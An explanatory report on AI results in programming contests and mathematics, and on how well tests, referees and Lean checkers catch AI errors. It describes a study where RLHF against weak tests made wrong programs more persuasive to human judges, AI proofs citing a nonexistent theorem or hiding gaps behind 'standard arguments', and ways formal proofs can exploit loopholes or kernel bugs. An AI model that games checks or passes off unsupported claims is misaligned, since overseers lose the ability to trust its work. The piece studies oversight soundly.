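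*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the two main student contests. In the final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three share one computer for five hours. A problem counts as solved only if the team's program passes every hidden test. Total time breaks ties, and each failed attempt at a problem the team later solves adds 20 minutes. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), school pupils work alone on six problems worth 100 points each. A program that handles only easier versions of a problem earns part of the points, and each pupil may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

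AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites about a dozen of the world's best programmers to a yearly final with two divisions. The algorithm division has problems with exact answers. The heuristic division has one open-ended task for which nobody knows the best possible answer, and a formula scores each program's answers.

Codeforces, a website that runs frequent contests, gives its users ratings similar to Elo ratings. Contestants gain points when they finish higher than everyone's ratings predicted. The strongest people have ratings above 3,500.

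### From the middle of the field to first place

In 2022, DeepMind tested AlphaCode on ten past Codeforces contests, and it finished around the middle of the field on average. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, had an estimated rating of 1,673, ahead of roughly nine in ten contestants. Its successor o3 reached 2,724 in early 2025, ahead of all but about one in 500. These ratings came from simulations of past contests. The table shows results on new problems.

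| Date | Contest | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | IOI | OpenAI just below bronze, level with the middle of the field |
| July 2025 | AtCoder heuristic final | OpenAI second, behind one human |
| Summer 2025 | IOI | OpenAI sixth against 330 people |
| September 2025 | ICPC final | OpenAI 12 problems of 12, best human team 11 |
| July 2026 | AtCoder heuristic final | OpenAI first |
| July 2026 | AtCoder algorithm final | OpenAI 8,300 points, best human 4,300 |
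| August 2026 | IOI | NVIDIA 535.4 points, best human 498.27 |

Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, was the human who won in July 2025. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that he won by 9.5% after ten hours and was "barely alive" by the end. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division that year.

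Two months later, at the ICPC final, GPT-5 solved 11 problems. No human team solved the remaining problem, but an experimental OpenAI model did on its ninth submission. Google DeepMind (2025) entered a version of Gemini that solved 10, enough for second place among the university teams. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI's system could run its code before submitting it but had no internet access.

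Sakana AI then won one of AtCoder's ordinary heuristic contests against 804 people, with an agent that used $1,300 worth of computing. OpenAI's system won the July 2026 finals much more decisively, even though the organisers chose a heuristic problem intended to favour humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

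In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the twelve finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that one problem took it about three hours. Borys Minaiev, an OpenAI researcher and former ICPC champion, said that six months earlier the company could not have solved most of the problems.

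NVIDIA's win at the IOI in August was narrower, and the olympiad's organisers did not supervise the run. The system had the same time and submission limits as the contestants, but used up to 760 high-end chips. It could write up to 1,800 programs for each problem and submitted 50 of them, using the scores of earlier submissions to improve later ones. Ficek and colleagues later ran a simpler version five times. Its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run would have lost to the best human.

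The cost soon fell. In November Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) listed two general-purpose models with perfect scores on a set of olympiad problems, at about $5 and $6.50 per test. A benchmark score is weaker evidence than a live contest, because models may have been trained on the published problems. The ICPC has no 2026 result. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* announced the final for November 2026, but the ICPC website now gives the dates as 4–9 April 2027.

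### How a wrong program passes

Suppose a problem gives a set of coin values and an amount, and asks for the fewest coins that make up the amount. One simple program always takes the largest coin that still fits. This works for every amount when the coins are worth 1, 5, 10 and 25. But with coins worth 1, 3 and 4, it makes 6 from 4, 1 and 1, when two 3s would do. If every hidden test uses the first set of coins, the program gets full marks even though it is wrong.

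Random tests are an inefficient way to catch a faulty program. If one random input in 100 exposes the fault, the program passes t tests with probability 0.99^t. That is 71% for 34 tests, the average number per problem in APPS, a widely used collection of programming problems. Getting the probability below 5% takes about 300 tests. Good problem setters therefore anticipate contestants' likely mistakes and write a test to expose each one, but programs with mistakes they didn't anticipate can still pass.

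Even official contest tests let some wrong programs through. *Codehacks* (2025) cites a check by Liu and colleagues of 541,552 accepted programs for 939 AtCoder problems. Extra random tests exposed at least one wrong accepted program for 43.1% of the problems. Each problem had an average of 577 accepted programs, so an error rate of about one in a thousand would be enough to produce this figure if the errors fell evenly across problems. The true rate is probably higher, since random tests miss many faults.

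The test collections that AI developers use can be much worse. CodeContests, a collection built to train AlphaCode, combines problems and tests from several sites. *CodeHacker* (2026) graded its tests on 2,000 problems, using programs already known to be right or wrong. Nearly 29% of the tests broke the rules of their own problem. After the researchers removed these, the rest still had large gaps:

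| Kind of problem | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One correct output | 99% | 24% |
| Several acceptable outputs, judged by a checking program | 85% | 22% |

The harm depends on how often the model is right. Using the figures in the first row, if half of a model's programs are correct, about 19% of those that pass will be wrong. On harder problems, where only one program in ten is correct, 68% of those that pass will be wrong, so training that rewards passing would mostly reward mistakes. These estimates assume that the model's errors are as easy to catch as the ones in the collection, and training may make them harder to catch.

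Developers of newer collections have started to check the tests themselves. *CodeContests+* (2025) scored each problem's tests on 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs, much as a human judge can be tested with planted errors. *Codehacks* collected inputs from "hacking" on Codeforces, where contestants read a rival's program and submit an input intended to break it. *CodeHacker* uses an AI agent to create such inputs. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) used only problems for which the researchers had the complete official tests, 83 in all. Test quality matters for comparing models as well as training them. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the researchers ran more tests.

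Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from real software projects are sometimes too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. A different solution to the same problem can fail.

### Tests for problems that nobody can solve

The two AtCoder problems that no finalist solved in 2026 were still within human ability. Problem setters normally solve their problems in advance, with far more time than contestants get, and use their solutions to produce the correct answers. So contests haven't yet had to judge answers without a human solution.

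Some methods would still work if they did. A programmer who can't find a fast solution can often write a slow one. For the coin problem, a program can try every combination, which is too slow for large amounts but hard to get wrong. Running both programs on thousands of small inputs would soon expose the tempting one, since with coins worth 1, 3 and 4 it fails on about a quarter of all amounts. The programmer has to understand the question but doesn't need to know a clever way of answering it. This method would still miss faults that appear only on large inputs, such as numbers that grow too big for the computer's memory cell.

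Heuristic contests avoid the difficulty differently, by scoring answers with a formula that doesn't require anyone to know the best one. The scores show which program did better on the chosen inputs, but not how much better a program could do. They are useful only if the formula measures what people want.

Models can write tests too. In the last round at the IOI, NVIDIA's system wrote programs that generated test inputs and others that checked whether those inputs were valid. It ran up to 1,000 candidate solutions per problem on 100 of these inputs, ranked them with a scoring script it had also written, and submitted the top ten. The official tests then gave the final verdict. Without them, a misreading of the problem could go unnoticed, because the model could make the same mistake in both its program and its tests. Comparing programs from different models would help only where the models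 make different mistakes, which isn't guaranteed, since strong Go programs have shared a blind spot.

One reasonable way to measure a model's tests is to count how many known wrong programs they catch. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) does this with 100,000 rejected human programs for 500 problems. But existing tests already detect the errors in those programs. A model's tests could catch every one of the programs and still miss a kind of error that no person has made.

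### What people miss when they check a program

Programmers often misjudge their own code. ICPC teams have a reason not to submit a program they doubt, since a failure can add 20 minutes to their penalty time, yet failed submissions are routine. Teams submit some of these as gambles when time is short, so the failures don't give an exact rate of misjudgement. Successful hacks on Codeforces, however, show that a reader can find a fault that the first tests missed, though nobody records the faults that readers overlook.

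Wen and colleagues measured this more directly in the programming half of their study of RLHF. They recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python and some with contest experience. Each student had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a problem from APPS, and could write tests and run the program. The students did not know whether the program came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

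The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they built a substitute. In a pilot, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program they judged. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with this substitute (0.59) than with whether the program was actually correct (0.49).

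After training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, but the share of its programs that worked barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, when random guessing would give 50%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 18.3 percentage points more of its programs after training. The trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Some passed every test a student wrote but failed others.

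The shortened stories that Chandna and colleagues found affect only the reading half of the study, and their rerun did not cover programming. But the programming model was trained to pass two easy tests, a cruder target than real human ratings, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when developers train against a weak test suite. The model was also small by current standards, and results from ten students with ten minutes each can't show what a champion would miss in an hour. Still, the students got nearly a third of their verdicts wrong before the model had this training, even though they could run the code. AI critics that point out bugs may help, but then people are no longer judging unaided.

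### Passing the tests and being worth keeping

Nobody has to read or extend a contest program later, so the hidden tests cover nearly everything the organisers care about. In ordinary software, a correct program can still be hard to maintain.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. A model has to write a patch, a code change that fixes the issue, and automatic tests decide whether it succeeded. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Nearly all the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and METR did not tell them which patches humans had written.

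The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR used this as the baseline, so a model would score 50% if they accepted half that share of its patches, or 34%. On this adjusted scale, the models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Many of the rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. In other cases the patch broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed faults in correctness as well as quality. The tests seem to have rarely failed acceptable patches. When maintainers looked at a small sample of patches that had failed the tests, they found an acceptable one for only one issue in 27.

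The gap was even larger in a 2025 METR comparison. It covered 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers, and none of the patches that passed the tests was ready to merge. The tasks were much bigger than in the 2026 study (human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17), so the two results can't show whether models improved in between.

The 2026 study probably makes the models look worse than they would be in practice, since each had one attempt and couldn't revise its work after a reviewer's comments. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and models have improved a lot since. METR found some sign that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference mostly disappeared when METR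 counted only models that were the best available when released.

Maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Standards may have tightened since, and the reviewers lacked some of their usual automatic checks. But there is no ground truth for quality that could show which verdict was wrong, so a maintainer's judgement is the best measurement available, though a noisy one.

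### The four dates for programming

Correctness and quality need separate dates.

- **(a) Parity: September 2025 for correctness,** when OpenAI's system solved more problems than any team at the ICPC final. Against the strongest individuals it came by July 2026. For quality, METR's results show that models had not reached parity by September 2025. Newer models need a new test.
- **(b) The best humans stop competing: July 2026 for correctness,** when OpenAI's system won both AtCoder finals. The date is provisional, because few contests have taken place since. For quality there is no date. AI now writes most new code at several leading companies, but it is also faster and cheaper than people, so this doesn't prove that its code is better.
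- **(c) Unaided judgement becomes unreliable: before parity for correctness.** Programmers have always needed to run code to find out whether it works, and the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment often misjudged it even then. There was probably no judging window for subtle faults, though nobody seems to have run the same experiment on champions. For quality the loss has not been shown. Maintainers still find real faults in small patches, but they are inconsistent.
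- **(d) External check: yes for correctness,** as long as someone can supply good tests. The tests miss any fault that their inputs don't trigger. For quality there is no comparable check, since the cost of bad code appears over years of later changes.

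## Mathematics: proofs that human experts still read

Nobody has to read the code in a programming contest, but for most of the history of mathematics, reading was the only way to check a proof. Mathematicians write proofs in prose and formulas, and they leave out steps that a specialist can fill in. A referee, an expert who checks a paper for a journal, has to decide whether each missing step can be filled in. If one can't, the whole result may fail. Computers can now check proofs written in special languages such as Lean, but many new proofs, including many by AI systems, still exist only in prose.

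### Olympiad medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six problems over two days, worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the answers by the olympiad's rules. But people had translated the problems into the formal language Lean by hand, and the systems spent up to three days on a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

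In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, with proofs written in ordinary prose within the time limit. The olympiad's markers graded Google's proofs, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Neither system solved the last problem, while five human contestants got full marks. A year later, the news agency AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores, matching the top seven of the 666 human contestants.

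Olympiad answers are fairly easy to judge because the markers have official solutions and an agreed marking scheme, which referees of new research don't have.

### First Proof: ten questions without published answers

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians posted ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but kept their proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try to answer the questions with an AI system. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that human experts had to grade the AI answers because a question can have several correct proofs. They set no formal grading scheme for this first batch. Suitable questions were also scarce, since a typical mathematician might produce only a few a year.

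The Sociable reports that public models produced confident proofs for all ten problems in the organisers' tests, but experts found only two of them correct. OpenAI also tried all ten with an unreleased model, under limited human supervision. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company acknowledged that it was hard to establish whether the proofs were correct without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI concluded after expert feedback that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. Another, in which it had been confident, was wrong, and several more were still under review.

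For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians contributed unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and another expert checked each proof.
2. The organisers kept ten problems that several public models had failed to solve in preliminary tests.
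3. Four AI systems had 24 hours to answer all ten, without human help, in at most twelve pages per problem.
4. Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard to grade the answers. They did not know which system had written which, and two or three of them reported on each answer.
5. The editors combined the reports into one verdict per answer.

The verdicts were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject". The first two counted as a pass. Referees had to treat a gap as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof received at least "minor revisions", however badly written.

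| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Failed | Cost of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 2 | 4 | 3 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | 2 | 3 | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton | 0 | 1 | 9 | $1,014 |

The first system returned nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 answers. Seventeen passed, covering seven of the ten problems.

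Castelvecchi (2026) reported the results for Nature in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. The title slightly overstates the human advantage, because the organisers chose problems that a person had already solved and that public models had already failed. Some of the strongest systems, such as Google's Aletheia, could not take part because they weren't public. The test is more informative about how well people can judge AI proofs than about whether people or AI write better ones.

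### How well the referees did

The referees usually had solid grounds for rejecting a proof. They built a counterexample to a lemma that one answer relied on. In another answer, they noticed that enlarging the shapes made the two sides of an inequality grow at different rates, so the inequality couldn't hold in general. ChatGPT based its attempted proof of a geometry problem on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

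Other mistakes took more expertise to find. In a problem about random processes, one answer cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, which means it can fail on a negligible set of cases. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error. They saw the same pattern in many of the answers, which gave routine steps in great detail but justified the hardest step only with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation that didn't support the claim.

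The referees could also recognise a good proof that didn't resemble the known one. For the same problem, the Zurich and Aarhus system took a different route from the human proof and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the system's proof essentially flawless.

The referees mostly agreed. The disagreements the editors describe were between neighbouring grades, such as whether an answer with a large gap needed major revisions or deserved rejection. But a few answers were close to the pass mark, which is why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system "six or seven" out of ten. They worked in the same building and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points, so the referees' verdicts were not fully independent.

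A pass is harder to trust than a rejection, because a referee who finds no error may have missed one. The reports also compare the AI proofs with the authors' own, which is not possible for a new result. Nobody seems to have tested referees by planting errors in proofs, but a recent project by the start-up Axiom Math gives a hint of what they overlook. It used AI to translate the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, into a form that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the project found 96 errors that mathematicians had missed in 47 published papers, but all were minor and correctable, and none affected the result.

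Thirty people graded the answers in two days, a process that Scientific American says normally takes half a year or more. Together they spent 60 working days, or about a day and a half of expert time per answer. ChatGPT's answers cost about $12 each. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading them a painful and thankless task. Some of the correct proofs were also tiring to read. One referee found a flawless answer quite difficult to check line by line because its technical arguments were tangled and unexplained.

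### New results that people could check

The First Proof problems all had human solutions. Three other results of 2026 settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for many years.

The first was Paul Erdős's 1946 problem of how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this with an infinite family of arrangements that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

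People checked this proof by reading it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that OpenAI sent it privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. One of them was Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems. According to Tech Jack Solutions, he was OpenAI's main critic the previous October, when the company announced solutions that were already in the literature. His agreement is more convincing because he had good reason to look for faults.

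In November a system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the 2009 Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem means that, for most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote on his blog that month that human experts had read and understood the proof. A computer had also checked it.

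The third result came on 2 December, when Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. In a finite-dimensional space, every linear transformation of complex vectors maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the whole space and the zero vector. Claude's paper constructs an operator with no such subspace. The Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in December that Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument and that a formal version had passed computer checks. A problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades can therefore have a solution short enough to read in an afternoon, though checking it may take longer.

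These proofs had advantages that most proofs lack. The problems were famous enough that leading experts were willing to drop other work, and in the last two cases a computer had also checked the proof. Less prominent results may have to wait for expert review. In August OpenAI published ten more proofs. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The proofs ran to 249 pages, and the accompanying files listed them as reviewed by AI agents.

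One of the ten dealt with two players who share quantum entanglement and play many copies of a game at once. The question is how fast their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen explains that he had proved a weaker bound in 2016 and that the stronger one had remained one of his favourite problems. Few people were better placed to judge the new proof, but he said he would need time to digest it. He presumed it was correct, partly because it supposedly came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

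### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems and had solved or partly solved these 372. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

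OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October the company had repaired 14 more manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research of this kind. The 17 manuscripts known to be faulty are only 2.4% of the total, but this is a minimum, because nobody could have read most of the manuscripts in four days.

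About 300 of the remaining manuscripts, roughly 42%, came with formal proofs of their main results. Most of the rest depended on human readers to check them. OpenAI cautioned that results without formal proofs might contain mistakes (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). There seems to be no public count of how many manuscripts people have since read and confirmed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) described the review as having just begun, and Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) predicted that mathematicians would need years to make sense of the release.

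At First Proof's rough rate of a day and a half of expert time each, 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 working days, or seven to eight weeks for thirty referees. This estimate is far too low. First Proof limited answers to twelve pages, while OpenAI's most celebrated manuscript, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, has 199. First Proof's thirty referees were also specialists in just ten narrow topics. Three specialists for each of OpenAI's 372 problems would mean more than 1,100 people, unless some could cover several problems. The profession could perhaps find that many once, but the model could produce another batch long before they finished.

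Some manuscripts also can't be judged on their own. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in rational numbers. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new manuscripts from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being right, the result would have an 86% chance of being fully proved.

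Bad writing also makes proofs harder to judge. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. A specialist with a strong interest in the problem therefore gave up without reaching a verdict on the proof. His reaction alone doesn't show that the proof was wrong, or that the others were as hard to read.

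Mathematicians may also lose their reasons to read proofs. Within seven weeks, a computer-checked proof of the full Riemann hypothesis had made the main result of the 199-page paper redundant, though the paper's methods could still be worth understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the 372 results if they understood them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as well.

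### Slowing the flow

Mathematicians were already struggling to check proofs written by humans. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. It needed corrections and grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed the proof in November 2026.

Some proposed remedies would reduce how much people have to read. A group of leading mathematicians that OpenAI had helped to assemble asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. OpenAI said it had followed the group's advice on how to publish, but it refused this request. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collects unsolved problems for which a computer can check any proposed answer. This avoids the labour and mistakes of grading papers, but it works only for certain problems, and the first set leans towards combinatorics and number theory.

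On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a preprint server where researchers in mathematics and many other sciences post papers before journals review them, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. A single submitter would have needed 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts under this rule, but OpenAI put them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Such limits protect moderators' time but do not add referees.

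### The four dates for proofs in ordinary prose

- **(a) Parity: July 2026 for contests,** with the first perfect olympiad scores, or July 2025 if a gold medal is enough. **For research, between May and October 2026.** The Erdős result showed that a model could settle one problem that had defeated the experts, and OpenAI's October release showed the same across many fields. This applies to proving a stated claim. First Proof's organisers know of no good test for choosing questions or building theories.
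- **(b) The best humans stop competing: no date yet.** In the olympiad, the best pupils and the best systems both have full marks, so the contest can't separate them. In research, the results of autumn 2026 make it doubtful that people working alone can keep up at proving stated conjectures, but nobody has run a direct comparison.
- **(c) Unaided judgement becomes unreliable: not yet, for proofs that a specialist has time to read.** The judging window for research has been open for between two and seven months. Volume is the binding limit so far. Experts found fatal errors in short proofs and recognised good ones that were new to them, but hundreds of manuscripts arrived in a day and there are too few specialists to read them. Difficulty may already be the limit for the longest proofs, and poor writing makes both problems worse.
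- **(d) External check: only if someone also produces a formal proof.** Otherwise a proof in prose has no test that is independent of its readers' opinions, and an error can stay hidden until another result contradicts it or someone reads it more carefully.

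## Mathematics: proofs that only a computer has checked

If mathematicians write a proof in a language that a computer can check, they no longer have to depend on careful readers. People did this for decades before AI could help, but the work was slow, and they nearly always chose theorems they already understood. In 2026 AI systems began producing millions of lines of such proofs. In November, one of these proofs settled the most famous open problem in mathematics before anyone could follow the argument.

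### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the most popular of these languages among mathematicians. A user defines the objects involved, writes a statement about them, and then writes a proof. For example, to show that the sum of two even numbers is always even, the user states that if a = 2k and b = 2m for whole numbers k and m, then a + b = 2r for some whole number r. The user then proves this by setting r = k + m and citing the rule 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). A small program called the kernel checks that the rule already has a proof and that it applies to this case. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

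People can break any correct proof down into steps this small, as *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out, but doing so has often been harder than writing the original proof. A shared library called Mathlib saves some of the effort, because new proofs can cite any theorem in it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the number of theorems at nearly 300,000.

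In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), one of Lean's developers, describes the kernel as the small part of the system that users have to trust. If the kernel works, it rejects bad proofs no matter how unreliable their author is.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Of the three standard axioms, one treats two statements that imply each other as equal, another allows a choice of element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets users treat related objects as the same object. Users can add more, including one that asserts the theorem they want to prove. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step and come back to it later. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, including any added axiom or "sorry".

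### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has promoted Lean for years, published a guide to such claims on his blog Xena on 12 November 2026. His post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), has four questions for anyone who hears that Lean has confirmed a theorem:

1. Does the Lean statement match the one the mathematicians had in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
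3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a fault in the kernel?

His example for the first question is a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Fermat meant positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, but Lean still compiles it because it is well formed.

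That mistake would only waste people's time, but one that makes the theorem trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to repair the statement by requiring the product abc to be greater than 0, but accidentally types "less than". No natural numbers meet that condition, so the theorem is true because there are no cases to check, and Lean would accept a proof a line or two long.

A Lean expert would spot either error in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. Axiom Math's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to state the theorem. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If a slip had changed one of the groups on the list, the real group would be missing and the theorem would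 be false. This is a good argument against random slips, but it is weaker against a definition that is too loose, since that would make the theorem easier to prove, and an AI system wrote both the definitions and the proof.

No program can completely take over the first question, whether a formal statement matches the informal one. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains that to check this by machine, somebody must first write the informal statement formally, and a person must then judge whether that version is faithful. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project on a result in quantum complexity theory, in which the team brought in an author of the original theorem to make this judgment with them by reading the statement and every definition it depends on.

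Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October's mass release, or one in eight, have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but counting every paper with Lean code as verified would give too high a total.

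The second question can be difficult to answer for the largest proofs. In September Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked Buzzard to look at it. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

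For the third question, a program called Comparator checks that the code proves exactly the statement in a trusted copy. Otherwise, a long file could redefine a term without readers noticing, so that the familiar-looking theorem at the end means something easier to prove. Computers can do nearly all the work on questions two to four, and Buzzard expected OpenAI's proofs to pass, but when he wrote, nobody had systematically run the tests on many of them.

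### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians believe the conjecture, but on 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI help, that it is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, as did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

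The proof was invalid because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, which Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). For one complicated kind of definition, the kernel didn't check part of the input, so a user could insert a malformed expression and derive a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including that the Collatz conjecture is false. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to the contradiction alone and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

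Nanoda did check that part of the input, but it had a different fault that happened to let the malformed expression through. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, is scathing about this in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura replies that Bailey's project had already fixed nanoda's fault, and that Kumar's proof passed only a week-old copy. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it, so independent checkers are more useful than Paulson suggests. But they are less useful than a naive calculation would imply. Two checkers that each miss one false proof in a thousand would together miss one in a million if their misses were unrelated, but this proof exploited a fault in each. As with KataGo's blind spot in Go, a good average record gave little protection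 against an input built to defeat the system.

By October Lean came with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which is a little circular, and a fault in the compiler could still cause problems. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked.

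### The Riemann hypothesis, day by day

The number of primes up to x closely follows a smooth curve. The gap between the count and the curve depends on the zeros of the zeta function. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have real part ½, which puts them on one vertical line. If he was right, the gap grows hardly faster than the square root of x.

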